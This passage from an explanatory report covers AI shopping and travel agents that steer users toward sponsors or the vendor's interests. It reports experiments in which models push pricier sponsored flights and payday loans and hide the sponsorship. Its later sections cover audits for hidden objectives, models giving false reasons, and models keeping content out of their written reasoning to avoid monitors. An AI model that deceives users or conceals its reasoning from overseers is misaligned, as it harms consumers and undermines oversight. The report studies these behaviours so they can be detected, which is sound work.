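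Rewarding completed bookings would remove that bias, since users accept hotel A more often. But it would also reward any wording that gets people to book, accurate or not. A reward for engagement would encourage the agent to make simple choices seem complicated, since that can keep a user talking. Anthropic gives the incentive to increase engagement as a reason to avoid even ads that are separate from the answer. The most useful conversation may be short, while a company that sells ads benefits when people stay longer and come back more often.

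Anthropic also says that developers do not yet fully understand how training goals shape a model's behaviour, so adding advertising goals could have unpredictable results. Anthropic sells an ad-free product, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but the difficulty is real. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises a similar doubt about whether users could trust the accuracy of a model trained to earn advertising revenue.

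OpenAI's separation of ads from answers is a useful protection, because an answering model that never receives the bids cannot learn directly from them to favour the highest bidder. But the company's business decisions could still let ad revenue influence the answers. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions of the answering model and kept the one that brought in more total revenue. A version that turned more conversations towards shopping would create more chances to show profitable ads. PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* reports that ChatGPT's early ad price was about $60 per thousand impressions, or six cents per view. OpenAI now suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. There is no evidence that OpenAI chooses its models this way, but separate code alone would not prevent it.

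The vendor's internal tests are important evidence because they can show whether the company knew about the agent's bias and kept it for the money.

### Steering that does not pay at once

A vendor may also steer towards an option that earns it nothing today. Google allegedly gave up profit on Google Ads for years to keep publishers on its ad server, and AI vendors could have similar reasons to favour the shops that adopt their systems.

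A vendor could make its agent prefer shops that accept the vendor's wallet. If the vendor charges no fee, it gains nothing from any one purchase. But as users get used to the wallet and more shops adapt their sites to it, a shop that stops accepting it would lose customers. The vendor could then introduce a fee. CNBC reports, citing Owen, that ChatGPT Wallet purchases could eventually become a new source of revenue for OpenAI, though the company has not announced a fee.

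The hotel model can include this if the commission counts expected future gains as well as cash. If hotel B's use of the wallet is worth $14 to the vendor over the next few years, that use affects the score as much as a $14 payment today. An auditor who looked only at current payments would record a commission of zero and find no motive.

An agent may also have an innocent reason for such a preference, since it cannot finish a purchase at a shop that blocks it. The user's instructions help to separate the two cases. Someone who needs a phone charger by tomorrow may want the quickest checkout. Someone spending $2,000 on a sofa would probably rather fill in a form than pay $100 more, so an agent that chose the wallet would be hard to defend.

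### What restrains vendors

A vendor that steers a user risks losing them. Suppose a subscriber is worth $240 a year to the vendor and would leave on discovering a steered booking. If moving that subscriber from hotel A to hotel B earns an extra $12, then over one year the steering is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. For a free-plan user who brings in $24 a year, the limit is 50%. Subscription income can therefore make a vendor more careful, because each lost user costs it more, but it doesn't guarantee this. ChatGPT's Go subscribers pay and still see ads, and a vendor could collect both a subscription and a commission.

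The result of the calculation also depends heavily on how often steering is discovered. If users almost never notice it, the vendor has little to fear from the subscribers it deceives. A public scandal is a greater threat, because it could also drive away users whose bookings were never steered. OpenAI, which has more than a billion weekly users, has a great deal to lose from such a scandal and calls protecting their trust its "North Star".

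OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had caused no change in its measures of consumer trust, and in August that those measures remained strong. This is evidence that clearly labelled ads have not driven users away, but not that the answers are unbiased, because trust would also stay high if users didn't notice a bias.

Competition gives vendors a reason to make stronger promises and to attack each other's weak ones. Anthropic announced its no-ads policy in February 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI confirmed its plans for advertising, and ran a Super Bowl campaign contrasting the two. Breaking the promise would do Anthropic serious harm because it has advertised its loyalty so widely. But EMARKETER's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat* points out that Anthropic could still change the policy, and the company says only that it would be open about its reasons.

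Anthropic also argues that advertising tends to spread through a product once the company depends on the revenue. OpenAI's plans give this some support. In August, OpenAI repeated its promise to keep ads out of answers, but in the same announcement it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. That could mean something harmless, such as a shop's own chat window, or promotion placed much closer to ChatGPT's answers.

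Competition can also encourage steering. An agent that earns commissions can be free, while a loyal rival may have to charge. Users see the rival's subscription price but don't notice that the free agent picks slightly worse hotels, so many will choose the free agent, like the naive customers in Inderst and Ottaviani's model.

Advertisers spend money and measure results, but in ChatGPT they see mostly totals, such as views, clicks and spending, which limits their ability to expose a vendor that favours itself. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system writes its own search queries to match ads to conversations, and that advertisers cannot see them. Privacy is a good reason to keep people's conversations from advertisers, but doing so leaves advertisers with less to check.

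For now, users can easily switch vendors. They can put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a few minutes and compare the answers. Switching will become harder as agents take on more of the work. ChatGPT already stores memories, saved products, reference photos for trying on clothes, and payment arrangements in its wallet. Users who leave have to set all this up again elsewhere, so a vendor could steer them a little more each year before they decided that switching was worth the trouble.

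## Do AI systems favour their operator or a sponsor when tested?

In experiments, most AI models favour a sponsor when their operator suggests it, and most people who shop with such a model do not notice. Shopping agents also have biases that no one instructed them to have, such as a strong preference for products near the top of a page. These results come from laboratories and mock shops, and none of the studies shows a major vendor secretly steering an agent for money.

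### Flights, homework and payday loans

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families. In the main experiment, each model acted as a travel assistant, and its standing instructions suggested, but did not require, that it favour a few sponsoring airlines. A user asked for a flight, and the model could recommend either a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one at $500 to $700 on a similar schedule. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a particular airline would cancel out. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

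Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users who appeared well-off and 49% of the time to those who appeared poorer. The extra $700 bought nothing the user had asked for, though the difference is partly defensible because a rich traveller suffers less from paying it. When the user could not afford either ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one in about 31% of trials.

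The size of the commission mattered much less. *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated parts of the experiment, gives figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the commission rose from 1% to 20%, the share of sponsored recommendations went from 15% to 10% for a user with $500, and from 93% to 90% for a user with $200,000. In the earlier hotel example, the agent's score for each hotel included w times the commission. This model behaved more as if the score were:

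score = value to the user + a fixed bonus for sponsors

A vendor can therefore steer such an agent with a list of partners and no information about what each one pays.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored airline. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative, which cost about twice as much, every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81 to 94% of trials, depending on the user and the reasoning setting. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight; the bias came from emphasis and omission. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it described it more favourably than the user's choice at least 93% of the time, compared with 4% or less for Claude 4.5 Opus. Across all models, 21% of replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price, and 65% didn't disclose that it was sponsored.

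The last two experiments concerned services the user might not need. In one, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the standing instructions encouraged the model to promote paid study services when the student would benefit. Every model solved the problem. GPT-5.1 did not mention a sponsor, but Grok 4.1 Fast did in 47% of its replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. In the other, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of trials, while every other model did so in at least 60%.

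*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the flight test shows only that models follow instructions, which it considers good for safety. The objection is right in one important respect, because the researchers wrote the instructions, so the results don't show how OpenAI or Google instruct their own products.

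Obedience explains only part of the pattern. One model followed the same suggestion 28% of the time and another 83%. The instruction about lenders applied only when a loan was necessary for the user's benefit, so each model had to judge whether it was, and most judged badly. A simple instruction also does not reliably fix the problem. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only for the customer, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

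### Repeating the flight experiment

*Just Ask for a Table* covers ten models that anyone can download, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The general finding therefore holds for a largely different set of models.

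The exact percentages are less certain. Both research teams used a second AI model as a judge to classify the replies. In the first attempt to repeat the study, the judge's output was cut off before it gave its verdicts, and the sponsored rate was measured at about 5%. After the researchers fixed this, three different judges read the same replies and put the rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about how often a reply hid the sponsorship, with estimates from 5% to 34%. Wu and colleagues' figure of 65% for undisclosed sponsorship is therefore weaker evidence than their figures for which flight the model recommended.

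The payday loan result has a different weakness. Software counted a reply as a promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so it would also count a warning against such loans. By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 96%. The researchers read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to show that it is so low. Even if none of them had been miscounted, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%, which would still leave a very high rate of promotion.

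The researchers also tried four short additions to the user's message. The table shows how each changed the sponsored rate for the ten downloadable models.

| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
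| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The two most effective messages told the model how to decide, which works well when only the price matters. This works less well when the choice is between a better breakfast and a shorter walk, because users would find it hard to state that choice as a rule. A table also leaves out any flights the agent didn't find.

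### Preferences nobody asked for

Models can favour their developer's products without being told to. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five companies with 660 prompts meant to draw out six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One was *brand bias*, or making the developer's own products look better than its rivals'. A Meta model that ranks Meta's Llama first among chatbots would be an example.

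On average, the models showed brand bias in 29% of the relevant conversations. The rate was 64% for GPT-4, 63% for GPT-4o, 10% for Claude 3 Haiku and 1% for Mistral 7B. These results cannot show that developers explicitly designed some models to favour their own products, although Kran and colleagues conclude that they did. A model may rate GPT-4 highly because its training data included praise from the many people who liked it online, and some of that praise may have been fair, since GPT-4 was a strong model when it came out. The prompts were also deliberately provocative, so 29% is not an estimate of how often brand bias occurs in ordinary use.

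Three AI models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, judged the answers. On brand bias, Google's judge was more lenient towards Google's own models than the other two judges were. An auditor who uses one company's model to check that company's agent could have the same problem.

Shopping agents also respond to features of a page that have little to do with the product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a mock shop where agents chose one item from a page of eight. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each model made almost 4,000 choices. The researchers moved products around the page and assigned labels at random, so product quality could not explain any effect of position or label.

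A product's position on the page had a large effect on how often agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Different models favoured different positions. The bias remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, and telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced it.

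Labels also changed the agents' choices. The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

These figures come from a statistical model in which a label multiplies a product's odds by e^b, where b is the measured effect of the label. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. For Claude Sonnet 4, b for "Overall Pick" is 1.06, and e^1.06 is about 2.89. The label therefore raises the odds to 0.32, or a chance of 24.3%.

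The same method gives the label's value in money. For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect of price is −1.62 for each unit of the logarithm of price. Dividing the label's effect, 1.06, by 1.62 gives 0.65, and e^0.65 is about 1.92. A seller who gained the "Overall Pick" label could therefore charge 92% more, and the agent would choose the product just as often.

Nobody paid for these choices, so they are not steering. But a company that ran both the shop and the agent could exploit them by giving its own goods the "Overall Pick" label or moving those goods to the top row, without instructing the agent to favour them. More encouragingly, agents were slightly less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored" on the product page, whereas most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested went along with a sponsorship in the operator's instructions.

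Sellers can exploit an agent's habits as well. When a second AI model rewrote one product's description, the product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. In three-quarters of cases, however, the new description had no significant effect.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found a different bias in a simulated market that Microsoft built. Some AI agents acted for customers and others for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and live music, and an order had value only if it met all of these requirements. A customer who paid $11 for a meal worth $22 to them would gain $11, but would lose $11 if the restaurant didn't have the live music they wanted.

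When the customers' agents started with the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But every model tended to accept the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave fast replies an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

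An agent may stop searching early because its model is flawed rather than because its vendor is saving money, which makes a disloyal agent harder to recognise. A vendor would also have a powerful way to steer the agent if it could decide whose offer arrived first.

### Whether people notice

In an early study, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads woven into its answers. Participants struggled to spot the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

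*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. The researchers recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

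The last column of the table gives the average detection score. A participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
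| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

About 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. The openly persuasive chatbot raised this to 61.2%, so it persuaded roughly half of the 80% who would otherwise have chosen another book. The chatbot that hid its persuasion persuaded about a quarter of them. Only 22% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

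The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly and described them at greater length. They also added warnings about the other books or described them flatly, and both were more closely linked to users choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise was. The link may not be causal, because the chatbots adapted to each conversation. Still, a user who watches only for exaggerated praise could miss much of the steering.

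The labels made little difference, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. The detection score may understate how much people noticed, because a participant could read a "Sponsored" label without thinking of it as bias. Some people may have liked the sound of a book they knew was sponsored.

The experiment does not show that the participants ended up with worse books. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out more generally that an agent's choice of product does not measure how much a person benefits from it. The sponsored books were randomly selected popular titles that participants did not have to pay for, so any loss is much less clear than with a sponsored flight at twice the price.

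There is some evidence that participants minded the sponsorship. After the researchers revealed it, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, and by an insignificant one point in the search group.

The search page is also a weak baseline. Listing sponsored books first had almost no effect there, yet more than a third of the hotels in the Danish competition authority's study paid extra for a permanent boost in the rankings. Ordinary paid placement probably works better in real shops than it did in this experiment, so the finding that a chatbot nearly triples sponsored choices may not hold there.

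The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded, even though one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had often declined to recommend the expensive flight and almost never recommended payday loans. It may have held back in those tests because the instructions were worded more softly, or because the harm to the user was more obvious than the harm of recommending a book that is a slightly worse match.

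### Audits of products in use

Far fewer studies test the products consumers actually use. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions in September 2026. They asked each one three times from the Netherlands, using a fresh, logged-out browser profile each time for ChatGPT and Gemini.

ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, with phrases such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It also called some product "best" in 73% of those answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. A confident recommendation may be useful to somebody who doesn't want to read a long comparison. It would also help a vendor steer users, if the vendor chose to, because a user who sees a verdict has less reason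 to consider the alternatives.

The recommendations were unstable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question twice, about 18% of all the products it named appeared in both answers. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. The overlap was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. So a traveller who asks the same agent twice and gets two different hotels has very little evidence of steering.

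ChatGPT and Gemini also relied on different websites. On average, only 5.4% of the sites they displayed for the same question appeared in both answers, and in three-quarters of comparisons the two answers shared none. This could matter commercially, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have licensing deals with some publishers and websites. But the audit did not test whether any deal or payment changed a recommendation, and there are many innocent reasons the products might differ.

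Advertisers can also reach an agent through the tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures real ads that appear in the results these tools return. The tool's operator places these ads, and the agent's vendor may not be involved. The user can still be worse off if the agent treats an ad as a neutral search result.

### Laboratory instructions and real products

Most earlier research on AI shopping advice sent researcher-written questions through an *API*, the connection that developers use to build a model into their own software. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested whether the API was a good substitute for the consumer product. They sent each question to the ChatGPT website and then, within a third of a second of capturing the answer, to OpenAI's API. On average, the two answers shared 12% of their displayed websites, and the figure for Gemini was 15%. The model versions may have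 differed, so using the API may not have caused the difference. Either way, a test through the API can give a misleading picture of what a ChatGPT user sees.

The flight experiment is also a poor match for ChatGPT's advertising because Wu and colleagues told their models to favour sponsors, and no public document suggests that OpenAI gives ChatGPT similar instructions. OpenAI says it keeps ads out of the answers, and Qiu and Mei say that ads across the industry have so far usually been separate and clearly labelled.

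The experiment more closely resembles a travel site or shop that builds its own assistant on another company's model. The site or shop can write the assistant's standing instructions, and a single sentence about preferred partners might be enough to make the assistant favour them. The model's developer may have promised not to let advertisers influence its own chatbot, but that promise would not necessarily cover an assistant run by another company.

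The experiments probably exaggerate the danger in some ways. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as its rival, and a real vendor that pushed such poor deals would soon attract complaints. The participants in the book experiment used the chatbot only once, so they could not learn to distrust it. People who use the same assistant every week might become more sceptical, though they might also come to trust it more.

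In other ways the experiments may understate what a vendor could do. Wu and colleagues changed only the instructions, whereas a vendor can also retrain the model or control which options it receives. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random. A real seller would promote a thriller to someone who likes thrillers, which should make persuasion easier and bias harder to spot. A vendor could also run thousands of small tests and keep the wording that sells best.

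### Whether newer models do better

Whether more capable models do better depends on the behaviour tested and on the developer. In Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, the more capable Claude and Gemini models were much more likely to favour the user than the weaker ones, and GPT models improved slightly. Among Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, the more capable ones were less likely to favour the user.

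The table compares older and newer models when they mentioned a sponsored flight the user had not asked for. Each range covers rich and poor users, and models with and without extra reasoning.

| Model | Left out the price | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83–99% | 84–91% |
| GPT-4o | 9–68% | 29–56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 74–97% | 30–54% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 45–82% |
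| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0% | 95–100% |

The newer models almost always gave the price, so a user could see that the sponsored flight cost more. But they were no better at saying who had paid for the recommendation, and Claude became worse. The sponsorship figures are somewhat uncertain because AI judges disagree about what counts as disclosure. Even so, the results suggest that honesty about price shouldn't be treated as evidence of honesty about commissions.

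In *Just Ask for a Table*, the two highest rates of sponsored recommendations came from recent downloadable Qwen models, released in February and April 2026. This may be partly because newer models follow instructions better, including instructions that work against the user.

Developers have also released newer models since these experiments. The newest OpenAI model in any of them was GPT-5.2, which the book study used in early 2026. By September, when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran their audit, ChatGPT identified itself to logged-out users as GPT-5.6 Luna, and Gemini's default model was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The audit recorded what those products recommended, but none of these studies tested whether the products would favour a sponsor if their operators asked them to.

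## How could users detect an agent that serves its vendor?

A user acting alone could catch an agent that overpays for a particular room, but probably not one that slightly favours hotels that pay its vendor. Detecting a small bias takes hundreds or thousands of the agent's choices, and usually some knowledge of the commission each option pays the vendor. Groups of users can collect the choices, but they need help from the vendor, its commercial partners or a regulator to learn the commissions.

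### Checking a single choice

The simplest check is to repeat the search by hand. If the agent paid $250 and the hotel's own site offers the same room on the same terms for $230, the user has lost $20, whatever the reason. The check is much weaker when the two searches turn up different hotels, because the user has to decide which one was better.

Comparing an agent's choice with a rival agent's is a weak test for steering, because honest agents can disagree too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that different AI models gave the same set of products very different market shares, although nobody was paying for their choices. Suppose two honest agents pick different hotels 80% of the time, while a steered agent and an honest one do so 85% of the time. A user who thought there was a 10% chance that their agent was steered should raise that to only 10.6% after seeing the two disagree. Agreement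 isn't very reassuring either, because the same hotel may pay both vendors.

The user can also ask the agent whether anyone paid for its recommendation. But in the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, models often did not mention the sponsorship. If separate software ranks the hotels, the model that answers the question may have no information about commissions.

### The arithmetic of a paired test

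A *paired test* gives an agent the same task twice and changes only what the vendor gains. If the agent chooses a hotel more often when that hotel pays the vendor, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the agent is steering users toward that hotel.

Outsiders cannot easily change how much the vendor gains from a user's choice. They could ask a hotel to join and leave a higher-commission programme in randomly chosen weeks. They could also compare ChatGPT accounts on plans with and without ads, though other differences between the plans might explain the result. Random assignment matters because popular hotels buy boosts more often, so even an honest agent may pick paying hotels more than others. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents on simulated shopping and lodging sites, randomly chooses which products the site favours, so the quality of those products cannot explain why an agent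 picks them.

Suppose an agent chooses a hotel with probability p₁ when the hotel pays nothing and p₂ when it pays. The number of choices needed in each arm of the test is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that an honest agent would fail the test one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would catch a bias of the stated size four times out of five.

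| Chosen without payment | Chosen with payment | Choices needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | about 4,400 |
| 50% | 56% | about 1,100 |
| 50% | 60% | about 390 |
| 50% | 70% | about 93 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of choices, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

A household that makes 100 purchases a year through its agent would need 88 years to detect the three-point bias and almost eight years to detect the ten-point one. It would also have little reason to try, because a three-point bias would cost it about $12 a year if each steered purchase costs $4, as in the earlier hotel example.

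The table treats the two arms as separate samples. Testers need far fewer choices if the agent reliably gives the same answer to the same request. They can then compare its two answers to each request, ignore the pairs in which it chose the same hotel twice, and count which way it switched in the others. An honest agent should switch towards the paying hotel about as often as away from it. If it switched six times, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. If payment changes the choice in 3% of pairs and nothing else does, testers need about 260 pairs for an 80% chance of seeing at least six switches.

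But if the agent chooses between the two hotels more or less at random, about half the pairs will differ anyway, and the testers will again need about 4,400 pairs. Consumer products may be closer to this case, since ChatGPT's recommendations changed a lot when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question.

To measure steering by AI travel agents, *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) compares a sales message for a travel package with a plain description of the same package. A model told to consider commissions wrote the sales message. A second model, playing the traveller, read both texts, and a fixed rule turned its impressions into a decision to accept or refuse. The study used 143 borderline cases, in which a small push could change the decision.

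With one model as the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant. With another, it raised acceptance by 3.5 points, a net five travellers out of 143. Even if nobody switched the other way, a result this one-sided would happen by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, of the time, which is above the 5% limit for significance. Liu then extended the test to 270 pairs and found eight switches, all towards accepting, which would happen by chance 0.8% of the time. Extending a test after it narrowly fails makes a false alarm more likely, so this is weaker evidence than a test planned with 270 pairs.

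The two texts also differed in more than the commission. Any sales pitch might do better than a plain description, so the commission may not explain the whole effect. A better test would compare two sales messages for the same package and change only which package paid the higher commission.

### Simulated shoppers

Software can send an agent thousands of requests, which a household cannot do. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a system that helps people test a shopping agent. One AI component invents a shopper with particular needs, another suggests products to ask about, and a third checks the finished conversation for problems. The study's shopping agent was simulated and ran on the same model as the components that tested it. A checker may overlook faults it shares with the agent, so an auditor would do better to use models from several companies.

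A consumer group could use hundreds of invented shoppers to test real agents in the same way. It would have to stop each purchase before payment or cancel it afterwards, so it could miss steering that happens at checkout. If it tested 20 honest agents at the 5% significance level, it should expect to flag one by chance, so it would need to repeat the test on any flagged agent before accusing the vendor.

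Agents that personalise their answers are harder to test. Suppose an agent steers the quarter of its users who seem wealthy by 12 percentage points and leaves everyone else alone. Across all users the bias is three percentage points, which takes about 4,400 choices in each arm to detect. Testers who knew to test only wealthy users would need about 270 in each arm. But a new account has no purchase history, so the agent may not treat an invented wealthy shopper the way it treats a real one.

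Frequent updates cause a similar problem. An agent that steers by six points for half a month and then stops will show an average bias of three points for the month. If testers run one arm before an update and the other after it, they may mistake the update's effect for the commission's. They can avoid this by switching randomly between the two arms, but the result may still be out of date by the time they publish it.

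### Pooled records and decision logs

Users could also pool records of their real purchases. About 1,060 households making 100 purchases a year would produce 8,800 choices in a month. More households would be needed if each stayed in one arm of the comparison, because purchases by the same household resemble each other. With ten purchases per household and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the sample would have to be 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, times as large.

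An auditor would need a *decision log*, which records the options the agent found, the commission on each option and the reasons the agent gave. Receipts alone would not be enough because they show only what the agent bought.

With such logs, an auditor could estimate *w*, the weight given to commissions in the earlier model of a steered booking. Suppose one hotel pays the vendor $12 more in commission than another. The agent books the higher-paying hotel whenever that hotel is worth up to $3 less to the user, and books the other hotel whenever the gap is larger. The agent is willing to give up $3 of the user's benefit to earn the vendor $12, so *w* is 3/12, or 0.25.

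This calculation assumes that the auditor knows what each hotel was worth to the user. There is no agreed way to measure this, and a vendor could always argue that the user would have preferred the chosen hotel for another reason, such as a better breakfast. The auditor can avoid much of that argument by counting only bookings in which the rejected hotel was cheaper, closer and better reviewed. An honest agent should rarely make such a booking. But a careful vendor would steer users only when the hotels were nearly equal, so this count will miss much of the steering.

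An accurate log can also leave out the decisive step. It will not list a hotel that the agent never searched for. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* studies how an agent can steer users through the questions it asks. An agent might ask whether the user wants a good breakfast but not whether they mind a fifteen-minute walk. The hotel with the better breakfast would then match every preference in the log, even if the user would have objected to the walk.

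The vendor also writes the log, so an auditor would want to check it against hotels' records of the commissions they paid and users' records of what they asked for. PwC's first study for British advertisers suggests that combining such records voluntarily would be slow and leave many gaps. Travellers would also have to trust the consumer group with records of where they had been and what they could afford. A regulator that could demand the vendor's own logs would avoid much of this work.

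### Reasons that may not be the real ones

The reasons in a log are useful only if they determined the choice. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by training 720 small models to follow hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. They trained some to give the true reason, some to give no reason and some to give a false one. A model in the last group might reject a car because of its horsepower but cite its colour.

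An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict the rest. Reading the model's stated reasons worked at least as well as any tool for examining its internal activity when those reasons were true. The best internal tools raised the auditor's accuracy by only three to five percentage points when the reasons were false or missing.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, also found that detection depends on what models write. They trained models to give biased answers to medical questions, for example by choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. The auditor did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. An agent that writes "this hotel pays more" in its reasoning would be easy to catch, but its vendor has a strong incentive to train it not to write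 that.

Newer models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Without showing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to. Comparing two hotels is much easier than solving these maths problems, so an agent could probably do it without leaving any trace in the log.

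### Access to the model and code

An auditor who can run the vendor's software can do the paired test properly by replaying real requests with the commissions deleted and everything else held fixed, including the random numbers used to generate the agent's answers. A few hundred pairs might then be enough to show whether commissions change those answers. The auditor can also check whether the ranking rules use commissions.

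Deleting the commissions does not remove a preference that the model learned in training. If the vendor rewarded revenue during training, the model may favour a hotel chain by name. The auditor could test for this by swapping the names of two hotels and leaving their prices and features in place. If the agent still chooses the same name after the swap, it prefers that chain, though the reason may be the chain's good reputation.

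Audits for *hidden objectives* look for goals that a model has learned but does not reveal. Researchers test the audit methods by training a model to have such a goal and asking auditors who do not know the goal to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) describes one such test, with a model trained to seek high scores in training and conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). Asking the model directly did not reveal it.

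In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same game to AI auditors (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). A single auditor succeeded only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many auditors at once and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most important tools were a search of the training data and programs that read the model's internal activity, neither of which a consumer group would normally have. Anthropic used this game while developing the auditors, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

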